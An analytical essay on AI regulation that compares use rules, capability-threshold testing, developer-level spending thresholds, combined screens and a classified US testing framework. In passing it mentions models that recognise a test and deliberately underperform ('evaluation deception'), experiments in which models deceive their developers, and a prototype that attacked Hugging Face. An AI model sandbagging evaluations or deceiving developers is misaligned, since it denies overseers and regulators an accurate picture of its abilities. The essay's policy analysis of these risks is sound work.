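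Use rules can be expensive as well. Ball and Ramakrishnan cite HB 1709, a Texas bill considered until March 2025. It would have required developers, distributors and business users, except small businesses, to assess AI that could affect people's access to jobs, loans and other services. On Ball and Ramakrishnan's reading, an employer might have had to write an assessment before advertising a job on social media, because the platform's algorithm influences who sees the advert. A court might well have rejected this reading as absurd, but employers would have had to rely on a court doing so.

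Wang and colleagues accept rules based on a model's technical properties as a last resort. They require that rules on use be impractical for the danger in question, that the harm be severe, plausible and attributable to the technology, and that the benefits exceed the costs. They give the example of catastrophic harm, such as the use of AI to create a biological weapon, where punishment afterwards may come too late. So they disagree with supporters of model-level screening mostly about everyday harms and about how much evidence of a catastrophic danger regulators need before acting.

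### How a capability test works

The argument for screening by model is that regulators should measure dangerous abilities directly. Such a screen would catch a dangerous model trained efficiently enough to stay under a compute limit, and a misleading description of the model's purpose would not change the result. In May 2024, 16 AI companies promised to define thresholds at which severe risks would be intolerable without adequate safeguards. Bengio and colleagues report that 12 companies published or updated plans for managing such risks in 2025.

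Raman, Madkour and colleagues (2025), in *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence*, advise comparing what people can do with a model against a "base case", which is what they could do without it. For example, a tester worried about chemical weapons might choose a harmless laboratory task that needs similar skills. One group of novices attempts the task with only a search engine, and another also has the model. The difference in their success rates is the model's contribution. The threshold is the largest contribution that the developer or regulator will accept before requiring further measures, such as stronger safeguards or a delayed release.

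Suppose the threshold is a rise of 20 percentage points in the share of novices who complete a task. Without the model, 5 of 50 novices complete it, and 12 of another 50 complete it with the model. The measured rise is 14 points, below the threshold. But the margin of error puts the true rise between about zero and 28 points, so it could easily be above 20.

Raman and colleagues recommend a margin of safety to allow for this uncertainty. A cautious developer might add safeguards unless the whole range was below 20 points. With 500 people in each group and the same success rates, the range would be about 9 to 19 points, and the model would pass. But few testers could recruit 1,000 people for every new model, and developers who apply a safety margin to smaller trials will flag some harmless models.

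According to Bengio and colleagues, several companies released models with extra safeguards in 2025 because tests could not rule out that the models would give novices meaningful help in developing biological weapons.

Researchers also disagree about how to set the threshold. Capability is an imperfect proxy for risk, which also depends on who wants to cause harm and what could stop them. Some researchers would therefore base thresholds on the probability and size of the harm. Raman and colleagues reply that estimates for rare catastrophes range so widely that they may not produce a clear threshold. They call for "good, not perfect" thresholds that err on the side of safety.

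### What a test can miss

A test can prove that a model has an ability, but not that it lacks one. Suppose a model writes a working exploit in 5% of its attempts, and the threshold is 50%. A tester who allows one attempt per task will find the model far below the threshold. But an attacker who lets the model try 20 times and can tell whether an exploit works will succeed 64% of the time, if the attempts are independent.

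More time to reason can have a similar effect. Testers therefore have to guess how much attackers will spend and how good their tools will be, possibly for years after the model's release.

A larger test would reduce this problem but would not help if the model recognised the test and deliberately did badly. Additional misleading answers would only make the wrong result look more precise. Raman and colleagues treat "evaluation deception" as a danger in its own right and chose it as one of their three case studies.

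Ball and Ramakrishnan point out that a capability threshold gives developers a reason not to look for dangerous abilities, since finding one brings new duties. This is a serious objection because the public depends on developers for most of what it knows about their models. Boeing had a similar reason not to draw attention to new software. Regulators could reduce the problem by requiring tests of every model that a simpler screen flags, so that developers could not avoid the duties by not testing, and by having outsiders run some of the tests.

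The same writers doubt that anyone can yet define some dangerous properties well enough to put them in a law. Researchers disagree, for example, about whether experiments in which models deceive their developers predict how models behave in real use. That disagreement is a good reason to keep a tendency to deceive out of a legal threshold for now, but the argument applies much less to hacking, where a tester can check whether an exploit works.

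### A secret American threshold

In June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order that made a capability test part of the US government's screening of AI models. According to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026), the order gave the Treasury and two security agencies 60 days to develop a classified way of measuring models' hacking ability. They also had to set the level at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". Developers may give the government early access to such a model for up to 30 days. The order's text, as quoted in the Washington Examiner's *Trump signs AI order creating voluntary system for early government access*, states that it does not authorise mandatory licensing.

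This threshold has the main advantage of model-level screening, since it depends on what a model can do, regardless of the purpose its developer states. But the government completed the framework in August without publishing it, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. Another law firm, Wilson Sonsini (2026), notes that the order does not define a standard for designating models and that developers will receive their results only "as appropriate". A developer would therefore find it hard to challenge a designation.

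There is a reasonable case for keeping the test questions secret, because developers could train their models to pass and attackers might learn from the questions. That does not justify hiding the rules about which models the framework covers and what happens to those models. Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, reports that large companies had read the framework but that the government had largely left open-source developers out of the preview.

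The scheme may also be less voluntary than the order suggests. In October, Conner (2026) called it a "de facto" licensing system in *The Many Open Questions*. *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), describes the administration as regularly using unspecified criteria to prevent releases. ARI wants Congress to replace the scheme with clear legal rules.

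### Regulating the developer

Ball and Ramakrishnan would attach duties to large developers instead of particular models or uses. They suggest, for example, covering any company that spent more than $1 billion on advanced AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to spend that much in the current one. They estimated in 2025 that five to ten American firms were developing the most advanced systems. A covered company might have to report regularly on any dangerous abilities it had found in its models and how it had tested for them.

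The rules would then not need to define a "new" model. Developers constantly adjust their models, combine them and connect them to other software. A law that requires a report on each new model must specify which of these changes count, while a regular report can cover them all.

Rules for the developer also cover dangers that no test of a single model would find. A foreign government might steal a company's training methods, or an employee might sabotage its safety systems. Two models can be more dangerous together. One might be good at acting on its own but lack secret knowledge about pathogens that a weaker model has. Testers who examined them separately might clear both. Rules for the developer could also cover a prototype that the company never sells, like the one that attacked Hugging Face.

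Ball and Ramakrishnan write that "there is no such thing as a safe model per se". They compare AI developers to banks, where a failure of controls can make a safe product risky overnight, and contrast them with drug makers, whose pills stay the same after leaving the factory.

The comparison with banks is apt but also cautionary, because Silicon Valley Bank grew faster than its supervision adapted even though American regulators sorted banks by size. The proposed threshold accounts for growth better than the Federal Reserve's four-quarter average because it includes planned spending. But a threshold only determines which companies to examine, and Silicon Valley Bank's examiners misjudged its risks even after it entered a stricter tier.

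An industry body could do some of the supervision. According to Lawfare, the US administration was considering a self-regulatory organisation whose rules would bind all frontier developers, subject to appeal to a government supervisor and then to the courts. According to a commentary from the Cato Institute, which favours limited government, existing public institutions are poorly equipped to evaluate the dangers of frontier models. The commentary cites the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, which oversees American brokers, as an example of drawing on industry expertise.

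Companies might write weak rules for themselves. ARI says that each of the three leading developers has abandoned or worked around some of its own safety commitments in the past two years. ARI campaigns for binding federal rules, so it has a reason to emphasise this. Even so, the supervisor should probably have its own testers and not depend on the industry's.

### Who escapes a spending threshold

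A company might try to stay below $1 billion by splitting its spending among subsidiaries. Ball and Ramakrishnan think regulators could deal with this because courts already have ways of treating related companies as one, and because few companies are large enough to try it.

Companies that really are small pose a greater problem. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025) explains that governments could once concentrate on a few large firms because better models needed ever more chips and energy, which officials could track. This becomes less true as developers find other ways to improve models. Training Claude 3.5 Sonnet cost a few tens of millions of dollars, so a company could pay for ten such runs and stay well below $1 billion, although salaries and failed experiments would add to the total.

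Rules that cover only large developers can also miss modified versions of downloadable models. The original developer may be large enough to be covered, but the people who later modify its model usually are not. Toh and Jain note that public websites host millions of models, many of them altered versions of a much smaller number of originals. A safety test of the original may reveal little about a copy that someone has retrained or connected to new tools. Regulators can make the original developer test the effects of such changes before it publishes the weights, but they have little influence over the copies afterwards.

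Ball and Ramakrishnan accept that their approach may be inadequate if dangerous abilities spread far beyond the largest firms. They admit that "we do not have any very good answer" on how to regulate the rest. They say strict limits on who may possess or use powerful models would threaten personal liberty and might not work without close international cooperation. They would invest heavily in protecting critical infrastructure, partly by using frontier models to defend it. They are probably right that the largest developers would still need their own rules, but those rules would mostly delay the danger until smaller developers caught up.

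### Combining the screens

Many proposals combine criteria. ARI would start with developers that have trained a model with at least 10^26 FLOP and spent at least $100 million on training in the past year. Government staff would then test the models and inspect the companies' safety practices. ARI wants both because testing can reveal that a developer ignored a dangerous result, and inspections can reveal that the developer never ran the test itself. The rules would also cover models that a company uses only internally.

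How regulators combine two screens matters as much as how accurate each one is. Suppose developers release 200 models in a year, 10 of them dangerous. A compute limit flags 9 of the dangerous models and 30% of the harmless ones. A capability test flags 80% of the dangerous models it examines and 10% of the harmless ones. If the two screens' errors are independent, the results are roughly as follows.

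| Screen | Models tested | Dangerous models flagged | Harmless models flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute limit only | 0 | 9 | 57 |
| Test every model | 200 | 8 | 19 |
| Test only models above the limit, and flag those that fail | 66 | 7 | 6 |
| Flag every model above the limit, and test the rest | 134 | 10 | 70 |

Testing only the models above the limit is cheap and produces few false positives, but it misses three of the ten dangerous models, more than either screen would alone. Flagging a model that fails on either criterion catches nearly all of the dangerous ones but also flags 70 harmless ones. ARI's first filter selects only developers that meet both its compute and its spending conditions, so it will miss more than either condition would alone. The ten criteria for American mines had the same effect.

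Toh and Jain take the opposite approach and place a system in the highest tier that any one criterion indicates. An AI agent that can act for long periods without supervision would go into the top tier even if it scored modestly on the other criteria. Its developer could not avoid this by declaring that the agent is for educational use, because "purpose cannot lower the tier that capability demands".

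How a model is used still matters in a layered system, because a sound model can do harm in a badly run office. In *Governing frontier general-purpose AI in the public sector*, Xavier (2026) proposes that public bodies monitor what models can do and also rate each use by its sector and how easy it would be to reverse a mistake. These bodies would agree on responses in advance, such as suspending a system if a certain pattern of incidents appears. This is a sensible way to avoid arguing about the rules during an emergency, but Xavier has not tested it in practice.

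The main objections to combining screens are the cost and the difficulty of dividing the work. ARI expects that the government could become expert enough to examine frontier developers but could not keep up as their number grows. ARI would eventually let private firms do some of the checking. In the final phase, each developer would choose one examiner for each type of risk and the government would assign another, which should limit the temptation to pick a lenient examiner.

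Several authorities may also regulate the same model. Ball and Ramakrishnan warn that American states could count compute differently, so a model might be regulated in one state and exempt in another. A Senate bill under negotiation in September 2026 would override state AI laws and let the federal government block the release of unsafe models. But Stan (2026) reports in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* that the negotiators disagreed about who should run the safety tests. Saxena (2026) reports in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that 11 bills, including one that would require outside audits of advanced developers, had cleared committee by then but had not reached a vote of the full House.

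Gaps between regulators are harder to notice than overlaps. PYMNTS's *Draft AI Legislation Seeks to Plot a Path Around Political Opposition* (2026) describes a draft American bill that focuses on frontier developers and leaves most companies that use their models outside its direct scope. One of those companies could give an AI agent access to a power station's computers, which no test of the model would reveal. The energy regulator might assume that the AI regulator had checked the agent, while the AI regulator might assume that access to the power station was outside its remit. The Buncefield fuel depot's two regulators failed to cooperate well despite having a written agreement.

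### What would change people's minds

Despite their labels, the sides partly agree. Ball and Ramakrishnan would keep rules for models and uses but give them a smaller role, and Wang and colleagues accept technical rules for some catastrophic dangers. The remaining disagreements are partly about facts, so better evidence could settle some of them.

Supporters of use rules expect the same model to be safe in one product and harmful in another, while supporters of model tests expect a dangerous model to be dangerous in most products. Regulators could test these expectations if incident reports always named the model, the product and the developer. If serious incidents were ten times as common in some products as in others built on the same model, supporters of model tests should give more weight to use. If replacing the model in a product changed the incident rate more than that, supporters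 of use rules should reconsider. Large differences in incident rates between companies with similar models would favour regulating developers.

The incidents of 2026 give some support to each view. Models behaved very differently in the same British test, but proper isolation would probably have prevented Anthropic's incidents. Choosing between the views would require many more cases, and even a good record of common incidents might be a poor guide to catastrophes.

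People also disagree about whether testers can measure a dangerous ability before it matters. Bengio and colleagues describe an "evidence dilemma", in which governments that act early may lock in rules that do not work, while those that wait may leave people exposed to serious harm. One way to check the tests would be to record what testers found before each release and compare it with what outsiders got the same model to do over the following year. If testers had missed a serious ability in only 1 of 40 models, sceptics should trust the tests more. If they had missed one in each of 10 models, supporters should stop treating a pass as proof of safety. For downloadable models, even a few misses could be too many, because nobody can recall the weights.

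International rules also raise a measurement problem. Koonin (2026), a fellow at the Hoover Institution, thinks governments can regulate how people use AI within their own borders but would struggle to verify what developers around the world are building. He would have good reason to change his mind if a method for checking training runs in other countries proved reliable at sites that were trying to hide them.

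People also disagree about how much harm false positives do. A 30-day review of a harmless model seems a minor burden to someone worried about biological weapons, but the developer may lose customers to a rival in that time. The delay can also make people less safe, since software companies could have used the model to find and fix flaws in their own software. Use-based rules like those in the Texas bill would place smaller burdens on far more businesses. If companies under such rules adopted AI as quickly as similar companies elsewhere, critics should worry less about those burdens.

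The American early-access reviews could provide some of the best evidence on whether the delay is justified. If the reviews nearly always ended without any change to the model or its safeguards, supporters should accept a higher threshold or a shorter review. Opponents should accept the delay if the reviews often uncovered serious problems that the developer had missed. Outsiders could judge this only if the government published at least the number, length and results of the reviews.
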